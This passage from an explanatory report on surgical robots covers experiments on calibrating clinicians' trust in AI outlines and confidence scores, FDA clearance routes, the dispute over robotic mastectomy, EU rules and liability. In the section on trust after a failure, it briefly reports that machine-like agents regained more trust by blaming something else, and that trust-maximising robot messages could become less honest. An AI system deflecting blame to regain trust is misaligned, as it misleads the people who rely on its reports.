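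Researchers could ask each man before surgery how likely he is to regain his erections with the robot, and how likely with open surgery. They would compare his answers with the hospital's records for similar men. Suppose he says 80 per cent with the robot and 60 per cent with open surgery, while the records show 50 per cent for both. He overestimates his chances with open surgery by 10 percentage points and the robot's advantage by 20. The researchers would also measure his anxiety before surgery, and his sexual function and regret a year later. If overtrust in the robot causes regret, men who overestimated its advantage most should have the most regret among those with equally poor function.

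That would still be a correlation, because optimistic men may differ from others in many ways. To test for causation, the researchers could show the hospital's figures to a randomly chosen half of the men before they decide. With about 300 men in each group, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in high regret from 30 to 20 per cent. It should also follow men who decline the robot, or it would miss much of the harm from undertrust.

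For surgeons, the experiment could take place in a simulator. Each surgeon would estimate how often a robot makes dangerous errors, then supervise it. Only some surgeons would have enough time to stop the robot when it made such an error. The researchers would measure the surgeons' stress and guilt, and ask colleagues who watched the recordings how much blame each surgeon deserved. If the colleagues blamed surgeons just as much for errors nobody could have stopped, that would be direct evidence of a moral crumple zone.

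## Which methods bring people's trust closer to a system's reliability?

Making people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's answer has the best record of the methods researchers have tried. Displaying the machine's confidence can bring trust closer to its reliability, but it misleads people when the confidence figure is wrong. Explanations improved clinicians' performance in fewer than half of the studies that measured it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from people taking advice from software, and no experiment seems to have tested these methods on surgeons supervising a robot that moves by itself.

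### How to tell whether trust is calibrated

A high score on a trust questionnaire is good news if the machine is reliable and bad news if it isn't. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so researchers usually vary how well the system works and see whether people's reliance follows. That means recording what people do both when the machine is right and when it is wrong. Two rates matter:

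- the correct acceptance rate, which is the share of right suggestions that a person accepts;
- the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong suggestions that she rejects. For someone supervising a robot, this is the catch rate.

A surgeon who accepts every cutting guide accepts all the correct ones but rejects none of the wrong ones, so neither rate means much alone. The surgeons who judged cutting guides accepted 60.6 per cent of the wrong ones and correctly rejected the other 39.4 per cent. A method that only makes people more suspicious will raise this rejection rate but lower the rate at which they accept correct guides. To show that people have become better at telling correct guides from wrong ones, a method has to raise one rate without lowering the other.

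Even these two rates can flatter people, because a person may accept a right suggestion only because she had already reached the same answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe a stricter test. The person decides alone, sees the advice and decides again, and the researchers count only the cases in which she and the machine disagreed and one of them was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas, which in plain words are:

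relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ (switches to right advice + refusals of right advice)

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ (refusals of wrong advice + switches to wrong advice)

A surgeon's correct acceptance rate can be much higher than her relative AI reliance. Suppose software is right about 80 images out of 100, and a surgeon would have been right about 70 of those 80 without it. She accepts the advice on those 70, but on only two of the ten she would have got wrong. Her correct acceptance rate is 90 per cent (72 of 80), even though she gained almost nothing from the software. Her relative AI reliance is only 20 per cent (two of ten).

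Most research doesn't meet this standard. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 experiments and found that they most often compared trust in a reliable system with trust in an unreliable one. If people trust the reliable system more, they can tell the two apart, but they may still trust both too much. Only two of the 96 experiments were in medicine, and none took place in the field. Raees and Papangelis found 22 newer studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but 20 of them tested people without relevant expertise.

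### The pituitary surgery experiment

The best test on surgeons so far is *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* (Hudson, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The pituitary gland lies at the base of the brain in a bony hollow called the sella, close to the carotid arteries, and surgeons reach it through the nose with an endoscope. The study tested software that outlines the sella on the operating video. Researchers randomly assigned 70 clinicians with experience of this surgery to a basic or an enhanced display, and 64 finished the online exercise, 31 with the basic display and 33 with the enhanced one.

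The basic group saw only the outline. The enhanced group also received an explanation of the model, earlier publications about it, and labels showing how reliable each outline was. Each clinician marked the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using the AI. The AI did worse on each successive clip except the last. After each clip, the clinicians rated their trust from 1 to 7.

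| Clip | Median trust, basic display | Median trust, enhanced display |
|---|---|---|
| AI at its best | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| AI at its worst | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 |

Trust fell in both groups as the AI got worse, so the clinicians noticed at least some of the bad outlines without help. It fell further in the group with the enhanced display, and the differences between the groups on the worst and final clips were larger than chance would easily produce. Trust therefore moved in the right direction, but the study can't show whether it reached the right level, because nobody knows what score out of 7 a bad outline deserves. If the AI did well on the final clip, the enhanced group's lower trust there may have been undertrust left over from the worst clip.

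Hudson and colleagues scored each outline by its overlap with the correct one (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is a perfect match). The clinicians' own outlines improved when they had the AI, but the enhanced group did not do significantly better than the basic group on either the best or the worst clip.

Better-calibrated trust might not improve surgery. A clinician who rightly distrusts an outline because of a warning label still has to find the sella herself. Her trust also affects the result only if it changes what she does. Someone who rates a bad outline at 3.67 may ignore it as readily as someone who rates it at 3.00, especially if she has already drawn her own. Outside surgery, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that displaying an AI's confidence improved trust calibration but not performance, according to *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual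 Bandits* (2025).

The enhanced display may still have helped by making scores more consistent. When the AI was inaccurate, the middle half of the enhanced group's scores spanned only 0.07, compared with 0.21 in the basic group. Consistency matters for safety because one badly placed outline can do more harm than several slightly imperfect ones. However, this measure leaves out the worst quarter of the scores, where the most dangerous outlines would be. The experiment also can't show which addition made the difference, since the enhanced group received them all together.

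### Displaying the machine's confidence

A confidence score is software's estimate of how likely its output is to be right. If the scores are accurate, outputs marked 90 per cent are right nine times in ten, and a surgeon can follow outputs with high scores and rely on her own judgement when scores are low. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons mock-ups of five additions to an AI outline of anatomy. The surgeons preferred a percentage or a coloured map of certainty to displays of how the software had reached its answer, but one asked whether 75 per cent was good enough to drill next to the carotid artery.

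Let *p* be the chance that drilling at that spot is safe, *C* the harm of injuring the artery and *c* the much smaller harm of pausing to check with ultrasound. Drilling without a check is better only if (1 − *p*)*C* is less than *c*, which means that *p* must be greater than 1 − *c*/*C*. If the injury is 1,000 times as bad as the pause, *p* has to exceed 99.9 per cent, so a score of 75 per cent is far too low. Confirming that a score of 99.9 per cent was accurate would take about 3,000 cases without an error.

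People often fail to notice when an AI's confidence scores are wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The AI's displayed confidence averaged 60 per cent (underconfident), 70 per cent (accurate) or 80 per cent (overconfident), depending on the group. Only 26 per cent of the people with the overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. They adopted wrong advice more often than people who saw accurate scores (41 against 28 per cent), and the advice improved their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points instead of 11.9. The underconfident AI reduced the benefit of advice similarly, because people rejected too much of its correct advice.

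Warning people did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's scores were too high or too low and gave them feedback during practice. Nearly three-quarters of those with the overconfident AI now recognised the fault, and they followed wrong advice less often. But they also trusted the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones. Overall, they did no better than people who had not been warned.

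In *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*, Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a version of the pituitary software during surgery on six patients. The software can display a label with a confidence score, such as "Sella: 92%", which it calculates by averaging the model's predicted probabilities over the outlined area. The researchers note that this score reflects the model's certainty and doesn't directly measure accuracy. The average can be high even if the outline is wrong along the edge that borders an artery.

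In the first patient, the software extended the sella outline over a carotid artery. The patient was not harmed because the surgeon was operating from a separate, unaltered screen and the team was using the AI only for training. Khan, Adams and colleagues also note that scores of this kind reflect how ambiguous a scene is, not how familiar it is. Software could therefore display a high score for unusual anatomy that its training never covered.

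Showing the score only when it matters may work better than showing it all the time. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Okamura and Yamada in which a cue appeared only when people were relying on the system too much or too little for its current accuracy. These people did better than those who saw continuous information about its performance. But a surgical robot would also need a good estimate of its own accuracy at that moment to give such cues.

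### Explanations

An explanation can help a surgeon if it gives her something to check. If software labels a tube as the gallbladder's duct and displays the reason, that the tube enters the gallbladder, she can look to see whether it does. A heat map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the software gives her much less to check. The neurosurgeons in the survey did not rank such a map significantly above an outline with no explanation.

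*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, clinicians accepted wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust or understanding, and lower trust is the right response to bad advice.

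*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, links over-reliance particularly to time pressure and to explanations that people found highly reassuring. Both could occur in an operating room. More detail doesn't always help. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see more of a model's inner workings were worse at spotting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

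### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If a surgeon marks where she would cut before the software displays its line, any disagreement is obvious and gives her a reason to look again. If she sees the software's line first, she may simply find it plausible. Requiring her to mark first is a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few methods that improved appropriate reliance, while displaying uncertainty and giving explanations based on examples or important features had no effect. The support comes from only a few experiments, mostly with lay people.

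Both groups in the pituitary experiment marked the sella alone first, so the experiment can't show how well this works for surgeons. But marking it alone first may be one reason the basic group did as well as it did.

Deciding before seeing the software's advice can also make people stubborn. *Knowing About Knowing* found that people who overestimate their own competence rely on AI less appropriately, and committing to an answer first probably doesn't correct that overestimate. Jackson and colleagues mention hospital systems whose advice made no difference to patients because clinicians rejected it whenever it conflicted with their first judgement. If the software is right more often than the surgeon, a surgeon who does this will make more mistakes than one who follows the advice.

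Having surgeons make their own judgment before they see the machine's suits some surgical robots better than others. Before a bone-milling robot starts, a surgeon could mark where she would place the implant and then compare her plan with the robot's. The pituitary software stays off until the team presses a foot pedal, which gives the surgeon time to find the sella herself. But she can't decide in advance on every movement of a robot that stitches or cuts by itself. At most, she could choose the next step and the areas the robot must avoid.

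### Learning from the machine's failures

Telling people how a system fails seems to help only a little. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in Britain to judge the output of software that looks for skin cancer. Each participant received one of five introductions. Only one reliably affected how closely people's ratings of each case matched the software's performance. It showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a mole could greatly change the result. On average, differences between introductions accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in how closely ratings matched performance. Examples of confident or unconfident predictions made no clear difference.

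Which set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in calibration, measured as the gap between people's ratings and the software's performance on those cases. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience of the software matters more than information about it, but the figures don't really support this. Even if everybody had rated every prediction at 70 out of 100, the gap would have varied between sets because the software performed better on some than on others. The sets explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

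People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, but they never found out which predictions were right, so the experience gave them little to learn from. Surgeons can have the same problem when the result of an error appears only on an X-ray or years later.

Training in a simulator can provide immediate feedback, but it has to include planned failures because a good robot fails too rarely for most trainees to see it happen. If a robot makes a dangerous error in one operation out of 200, a trainee who watches 20 operations has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none (0.995^20 ≈ 0.905). Planned failures let trainees learn how an error begins and practise stopping it.

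The evidence for training users comes from fields other than surgery. In Wischnewski and colleagues' review, a training phase helped people calibrate their trust in an automated teammate, and drivers who learned about a self-driving car's abilities and limits had fewer accidents when using the less capable version. Feedback on performance had mixed results.

A trainee who sees the robot fail in every fifth simulated operation may expect far too many failures, and that impression could be hard to correct. The review describes an experiment in which people judged a system that dropped from perfect to 80 per cent reliability as worse than one that stayed at 80 per cent throughout. When a system improved to 80 per cent, their opinion of it did not rise to match. Trainers should therefore use the simulator to teach what failures look like, and teach the failure rate separately from real records.

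### Stopping and handing over

A robot could also stop and call the surgeon when its estimated uncertainty is high, so she doesn't have to watch every movement equally closely. Most research on such requests is about self-driving cars. Wischnewski and colleagues report that displaying the car's uncertainty helped drivers calibrate their trust, although in some studies such cues also increased their workload.

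False alarms are the main difficulty when errors are rare. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error in 5 out of 1,000 operations. If its warning system detects four of those errors but also stops the robot unnecessarily in 5 per cent of the other operations, the surgeon would get about 54 alarms, of which only four would be real. She might soon start to dismiss them. In one experiment in the review, false alarms lowered trust more than missed events did.

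When a warning system misses one error in five, a surgeon who has learned to wait for the alarm is less likely to catch that error than one who never had an alarm. Suppose she stops 90 per cent of the errors that trigger a warning but only 30 per cent of the others. She then stops 78 per cent overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3). If she would have stopped 80 per cent by watching closely without any warnings, the system has made the patient slightly less safe.

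A robot also has to be able to stop safely. A bone mill can usually pause without harm, but a robot that stops halfway through sealing a bleeding vessel leaves the surgeon with an emergency. The handover can go wrong, as it did in one of the four rabbits, so engineers need to test it as part of the operation.

### Trust after a failure

Researchers have tried to restore trust after a failure by having robots apologise, explain or promise to do better. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks based on construction work. Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell sharply when it failed. After failing, it displayed a sad face, played an apology and asked for a second chance. People regained 44 per cent of the lost trust in one task and 38 per cent in the other.

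Most of the recovery was in people's ratings of the robot's communication, while their ratings of its competence recovered only partly. That is fairly sensible, since an apology is no evidence that the robot will work next time. Other experiments in Wischnewski and colleagues' review had conflicting results on what works best. In one, apologies restored more trust than denials. In another, promises and explanations restored more than apologies, and in two others, including one by Robinette's team, apologies had no effect. In one experiment, machine-like agents even regained more trust by blaming something else than by accepting blame. A manufacturer that designed its robot's messages to restore as much trust as possible might therefore make them less honest.

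A robot's friendly manner can raise trust even when the robot has made no mistake that damaged it. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), a small pilot study, found that people trusted a robot more when it offered encouragement and help unprompted, although they were not reliably more accurate at solving puzzles with it. Like the spine robot demonstration at the Swiss open day, the friendly manner raised trust without showing people how often the robot fails.

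Successful operations after a failure are evidence of reliability, but it can take many of them to offset one failure. Suppose a surgeon thinks it equally likely that her new robot fails in 0.1 per cent or in 5 per cent of operations, and it fails in the first one. The odds become 50 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. Each later success multiplies those odds by only 0.95/0.999, so it would take 78 successes without another failure to bring them back to even. People may regain trust sooner than that. Lee and Moray found that trust recovered quickly after a temporary malfunction, according to Wischnewski and colleagues.

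After a failure, an explanation can shorten the wait before trusting the robot again if it identifies a cause that has been fixed. If an engineer has replaced and tested a worn cable that stopped the robot, the failure is weaker evidence that the robot will fail in the next operation, but the surgeon still has to ask whether other cables are wearing out. After a software fault such as the misplaced curette tip in TruDi, the corrected version needs its own tests because the correction is another change to the machine.

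If a surgeon trusted a robot too much before it failed, losing trust may have brought her closer to the right level, and restoring it would undo the correction. If her trust was already at the right level and the failure was one of the few that the robot's record predicts, her trust should fall only slightly. Hospitals can tell these cases apart only by comparing how often she expected the robot to fail with how often it does. A measure of how much trust an apology regained doesn't include that comparison.

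## Who approves a surgical robot, and who answers when it fails?

In the United States, the FDA lets companies sell most surgical robots once they show that the robots are about as safe and effective as devices already on sale. This comparison may reveal little about harms that take years to appear, such as a cancer returning. The FDA has no specific rules yet for robots that operate by themselves. When a robot injures a patient, the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer may each be liable, but the patient may get no compensation for a mistake that nobody could have stopped.

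### What the FDA's permission means

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what the manufacturer has to prove. An FDA official, Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, described the main routes to market in a talk on 4 August:

| Route | What the manufacturer has to show | What a patient can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance, mostly for moderate-risk devices | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | It should do about as well as the older device, however good that was |
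| De Novo, for moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on sale | Specific safeguards can control the risks of this new kind of device | The FDA judged the device on its own merits, though perhaps without a large trial |
| Premarket approval, for high-risk devices | The device itself is safe and effective | Direct evidence supports this use, but rare or late harms may still be unknown |
| Humanitarian exemption, for conditions with fewer than 8,000 American patients a year | The probable benefit outweighs the risk | The device may help, but nobody has had to prove that it does |

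In the United States, most surgical robots reach the market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer chooses a device already on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions.

The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an older device, and so on back to devices sold before May 1976, when the present law took effect. Small differences can add up along the chain. Suppose five successive devices each had a complication rate 20% higher than the one before, a rise too small for a modest trial to detect. The last would have about two and a half times the original rate (1.2^5 ≈ 2.49).

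Robots that do part of the work by themselves have also used this route. The FDA cleared the TSolution One bone mill as substantially equivalent to an earlier device. It also cleared one of Agler's examples, the Maestro, which uses machine learning to keep the camera centred on an instrument. The AquaBeam, a water-jet robot for enlarged prostates, had no suitable earlier device to compare it with, so it came to market through the De Novo pathway in 2017.

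FDA clearance is different from approval. In a clearance letter for the da Vinci SP, FDA (2025) referred Intuitive to a regulation on "misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which bars companies from suggesting that clearance amounts to official approval. A patient who reads that a da Vinci is "FDA-approved" therefore gets an exaggerated idea of what the agency decided.

Clearance also covers only the uses on the label. The FDA regulates devices, not the practice of medicine, so a surgeon may legally use a cleared robot for an operation the agency has never reviewed. A patient who wants to know what the FDA has reviewed should therefore ask about her operation as well as the robot.

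### The dispute over robotic mastectomy

In a December 2025 letter, the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP robot for a new use, nipple-sparing mastectomy. In this operation, the surgeon removes the breast tissue to treat or prevent cancer but keeps the nipple and most of the skin.

The predicate was the same robot with a different label. Intuitive stated in its summary, which the FDA published with the letter, that the machine had not changed. It argued that the robot's intended use, helping surgeons control their instruments accurately, had not changed either. Under that broad definition, removing a breast is another task for the same tool. A narrower definition, such as removing a cancer so that it doesn't return, would have made the comparison much harder.

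Intuitive supported the new label with an operation on both breasts of one cadaver and results from a randomised trial. The trial compared 26 women who had robotic surgery with 27 who had open surgery. One woman in the robotic group and six in the open group had serious complications. Each group had 27 breasts with cancer, and pathologists found cancer at or very near the edge of the removed tissue from four breasts in the robotic group and five in the open group. Robotic mastectomies took 128 minutes per breast, compared with 85 for open ones. Intuitive concluded that the results were comparable and did "not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness".

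In February 2026, three officers of a patient-safety group called HARMS asked the FDA to remove mastectomy from the label until long-term results are available. In their *Citizen Petition* (Noorchashm, Paasche-Orlow and Simon, 2026), they argue that short-term results don't reliably predict whether a cancer will return or how long patients will live. They point out that the FDA warned in 2019 and 2021 that nobody had established the safety of robots for mastectomy. The agency took both warnings off its website in 2024 and, according to the petition, didn't explain why.

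They also object that the FDA cleared the new use while the trial was still running. The trial had an investigational device exemption, which allows a device to be tested on patients for a use the FDA has not authorised, under conditions that include informed consent and monitoring. The petitioners argue that clearance exposed patients outside the trial to the same uncertainty without those protections and weakened the company's incentive to finish the research. In Northeastern Law's *Amy J. Reed Collaborative/HARMS Petitions FDA to Rescind Robotic Mastectomy Clearance* (2026), Noorchashm calls the decision "either a significant regulatory error or fraud".

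Intuitive made its earlier statements in response to the FDA's warnings, not to this petition. After the first warning, Intuitive said it did not promote the da Vinci for mastectomy, a use the FDA had not cleared. After the second, it said it followed the agency's rules and was running an approved study of preventive mastectomy. The clearance summary remains the company's fullest published case for the new use.

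The trial's fuller results support the clearance on short-term safety. The American Society of Breast Surgeons' press release *Robotic Reboot* (2026) reports on 74 women, 37 in each group. Within 42 days, three women had serious complications after robotic surgery and eight after open surgery, a difference that could be due to chance. Six women in each group had cancer at or very near the edge of the removed tissue, and no cancer had returned in either group.

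That last result is much weaker evidence than it sounds. With no recurrences among 37 women, the true recurrence rate could still be as high as about 8 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound). The women had their operations between August 2023 and December 2025, and the results came out in May 2026, so the researchers had followed some of them for only a few months and none for three years.

The researchers plan to follow the women for five years, but the groups are probably too small to show whether cancer returns more often after robotic surgery. Suppose it returns within five years in 5 per cent of women after open surgery, and robotic surgery doubles that rate. With 37 women in each group, one would expect about two recurrences after open surgery and four after robotic surgery, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial would need about 435 women in each group to have an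 80 per cent chance of detecting that doubling.

The best argument for trusting the robot anyway is that the surgeon removes the same tissue through a smaller cut, so if she removes it as completely, the cancer should return no more often. That is plausible, but surgeons had a similar reason to trust keyhole surgery for early cervical cancer until the LACC trial showed that it was worse than open surgery.

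The petitioners were right that clearance could undermine the research. According to the press release, the trial stopped before reaching its planned size because the FDA had cleared the device. The petitioners' suggestion that the agency acted improperly has much less support. They point out that a former FDA official whose office oversaw such reviews now works for Intuitive, but the petition contains no evidence that he influenced the decision.

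Withdrawing the clearance may also be legally difficult. The petition cites a 2014 court ruling that lets the FDA rescind a clearance involving fraud or other misconduct, but relying on weak evidence is not in itself misconduct. Restoring the warnings would be easier and would tell patients the most important limit of the evidence, which is that it covers complications in the first weeks but not the return of cancer. The petition also asks for further requirements on the manufacturer if the FDA keeps the clearance. It would be useful to require a record of every robotic mastectomy and whether the cancer returned, so that hospitals could follow far more women than the trial did.

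Noorchashm and Simon have since asked the FDA to investigate the Mayo Clinic for promoting the operation, according to Northeastern Law's *Amy J. Reed Collaborative/HARMS Petitions FDA to Investigate Mayo Clinic* (2026).

### American plans for robots that act by themselves

In September 2026 the FDA published what appears to be its first draft guidance specifically on surgical robots. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the 50-page document explains what the agency wants in applications. It covers the delay between the surgeon's hand and the instrument, control of the instrument's position and movement, the surgeon's view, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. These topics match many of the ways a da Vinci can fail.

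The draft excludes autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon controls from outside the operating room, although the FDA thinks some of the advice in it may be relevant to them. It also excludes robotic catheters, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's summary. The stroke robot that Philips is developing therefore seems to be excluded both as a catheter system and as an autonomous one. ARPA-H, which is in the same government department as the FDA, is offering up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous robots of this and other kinds.

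The draft covers remote-controlled systems under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision". Bone mills are harder to classify because a surgeon supervises them but doesn't steer them.

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, align the draft with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal tests and simulation. The request about simulation matters most for autonomous robots, because simulators measure rare failures poorly. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that guidance on surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Final guidance would not be legally binding, but manufacturers usually follow it.

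The FDA is aware of the problems of human supervision. In her August talk, Agler listed automation bias (overtrust) and users who reject good recommendations (undertrust) among the risks of autonomous devices. She also listed operators who lose track of the patient's condition, errors that happen too fast for anyone to stop, and devices that fail to adapt to unusual anatomy. The benefits she listed were greater consistency, less staff fatigue and access to treatment in remote places.

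Agler recommended several kinds of testing, including animal studies, clinical studies and human factors testing, in which researchers watch people use the device. If the FDA asked for human factors tests to include planned failures, they could measure how many of a robot's errors a surgeon catches. Tests in which the robot always works would show only that surgeons can operate the controls.

She also warned manufacturers that adding autonomy to a moderate-risk device may mean it needs premarket approval. This would be a large change for surgical robots, because a company that now compares its robot with an older one would have to prove directly that the new one is safe and effective.

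The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remote-controlled robots on 2 and 3 December. According to FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the workshop was held to hear the experiences and opinions of manufacturers, health workers, patients and others, not to make rules. It covered terminology, technical questions, benefits and risks, and future policy. The terminology matters because researchers still disagree about which level of autonomy some existing robots have, and a rule that depended on the level would give manufacturers a reason to claim the lower one.

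A separate FDA discussion paper covers medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The agency issued it on 18 August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper proposes grading a device's risk by how much it does without a human and how much harm an error could do. Software that drafts notes for a surgeon to correct would score low on both measures, while a robot that chose where to cut would score high. The ASCO Post describes the proposal as a basis for discussion, not draft guidance.

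The two scales work better than autonomy alone, because an automatic camera can work without help and still do little damage. But the scales leave out how likely an error is and whether a supervisor could stop it. Two robots with the same autonomy and worst outcome could differ greatly in both respects.

The discussion paper also considers devices built on another company's general-purpose AI model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that the model's developer may decide when to change the model. A surgical robot that depended on such a model could therefore behave differently without its manufacturer deciding to change it. The FDA suggests that developers could give the agency confidential information about their models, but the device manufacturer would still have to show that the device was safe.

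### European rules

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, private inspection organisations called notified bodies, rather than an EU agency, check the manufacturer's evidence for a surgical robot, including a clinical evaluation. National authorities appoint and supervise these organisations. If the robot passes, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU. The mark means that the robot has met the legal requirements, but it doesn't show that the robot did better than surgery by hand.

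The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for AI it classes as high-risk, including AI in medical devices that a notified body must check. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Hospitals must assign supervision to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties had not yet taken effect for medical devices in December 2026.

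A surgeon who knows about automation bias may still succumb to it, and warnings did not improve people's overall results in the experiment with city photographs. A manufacturer might satisfy a weak reading of Article 14 with a warning in the manual and a stop button, even if surgeons missed most of the robot's errors. A stricter reading of "effectively" would require evidence that supervisors can catch those errors in time.

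The AI Act doesn't apply to every robot that acts by itself. Its definition of an AI system excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover a bone mill with a conventional cutting program. It probably doesn't cover a da Vinci that only copies the surgeon's movements either. The Medical Device Regulation still applies to both.

### Who can be liable

An injured patient can generally make three kinds of claim. She can sue the surgeon for negligence if he or she did not act as a reasonably competent surgeon would have. She can sue the hospital if it let an untrained surgeon use the robot or failed to maintain it, and sometimes for the surgeon's negligence if it employs the surgeon. The manufacturer may be liable if the robot was defective or came without adequate warnings. One injury can lead to all three claims, as in the chest operation where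 a component failed and a poorly trained team could not clear the fault.

An American case, *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, shows how these responsibilities overlap. In 2008 a surgeon in Washington State used a da Vinci to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised robotic operation. Taylor was obese, and Intuitive had advised surgeons against choosing obese patients. His rectum tore during the operation, the surgeon had to switch to open surgery, and Taylor had severe complications. He died in 2012.

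Taylor's widow settled with the surgeon and the hospital but took Intuitive to trial, arguing that the company had not given adequate warnings. The jury found for Intuitive in 2013. In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

Manufacturers of medical products can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass on what matters. Intuitive argued that its warnings to the surgeon were enough. The court held that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. A hospital can't set sensible training requirements if only its surgeons know the risks. The court did not find that Intuitive's warnings were inadequate, and its ruling binds only courts in Washington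 State.

FDA clearance doesn't settle whether a surgeon was negligent. Noorchashm and colleagues argue that the agency encouraged malpractice by clearing robotic mastectomy, because the operation is not the standard treatment for breast cancer. They are right that a surgeon can't rely on the clearance alone to justify her choice, but their argument goes too far. Every new operation starts out as non-standard, and a trained surgeon who explains the uncertainty and offers the usual alternative is not necessarily negligent.

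### How autonomy would change liability

With a da Vinci, a court can ask whether the surgeon moved the instrument competently, but with a robot that moves by itself, it would have to ask whether a competent supervisor would have stopped the robot. If the instrument reached an artery in half a second, even a competent supervisor may well not have stopped it. A surgeon could also argue that most of her colleagues would have missed the same error, and the mock-AI experiment suggests they often would.

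That argument would protect the surgeon from unfair blame, but the patient would have to seek compensation elsewhere. She could sue the manufacturer, but showing that the robot made a mistake would not be enough. Many American courts also expect someone who challenges a product's design to show that a safer design was feasible. This could be very hard with a neural network, because even its engineers may be unable to say why it moved the robot as it did. A recording of the camera picture, the robot's commands and the surgeon's responses would help, if the patient's lawyers could get it.

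A device's route through the FDA also affects a patient's right to sue the manufacturer. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a 510(k) device, largely because that process had focused on equivalence rather than safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled that premarket approval blocks most claims under state law that a device was unsafe, unless the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements. If autonomy moved surgical robots from 510(k) clearance to premarket approval, as Agler suggested it might, patients would have better evidence before an operation but less chance of compensation from the manufacturer.

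This rule exists because a jury sees only the injured patient, while the FDA weighs the benefits to everyone else. A robot that injures 1 patient in 1,000 is safer than surgeons who injure 3 in 1,000, but large damages could still drive it off the market. However, the rule depends on the FDA having had good evidence about serious injuries, and a trial of a few hundred patients would be too small to provide it.

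The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, would give a patient injured after a faulty software update a clearer claim than before. It treats software as a product and can hold manufacturers liable for defects that their updates introduce. Courts may presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely.

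Another option is to compensate injured patients without asking who was at fault, as some countries already do for medical injuries. If a robot seriously injured 1 patient in 1,000 and the average payment was $500,000, the scheme would cost $500 per operation, plus administration. Charging manufacturers according to their robots' injury rates would give them a reason to make the robots safer, but it would be difficult to decide which injuries the robots caused.

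## How should a patient, a surgeon or a hospital decide how far to rely on a robot?

Relying on a surgical robot, even an imperfect one, makes sense when it is expected to do less harm than the best alternative available to the patient. A good robot is still the wrong choice if a surgeon the patient can reach would do better without it. The error rates of a new autonomous robot are so uncertain that it will often be sensible to operate by hand or to use the robot only within a trial.

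### Comparing the robot with the alternative

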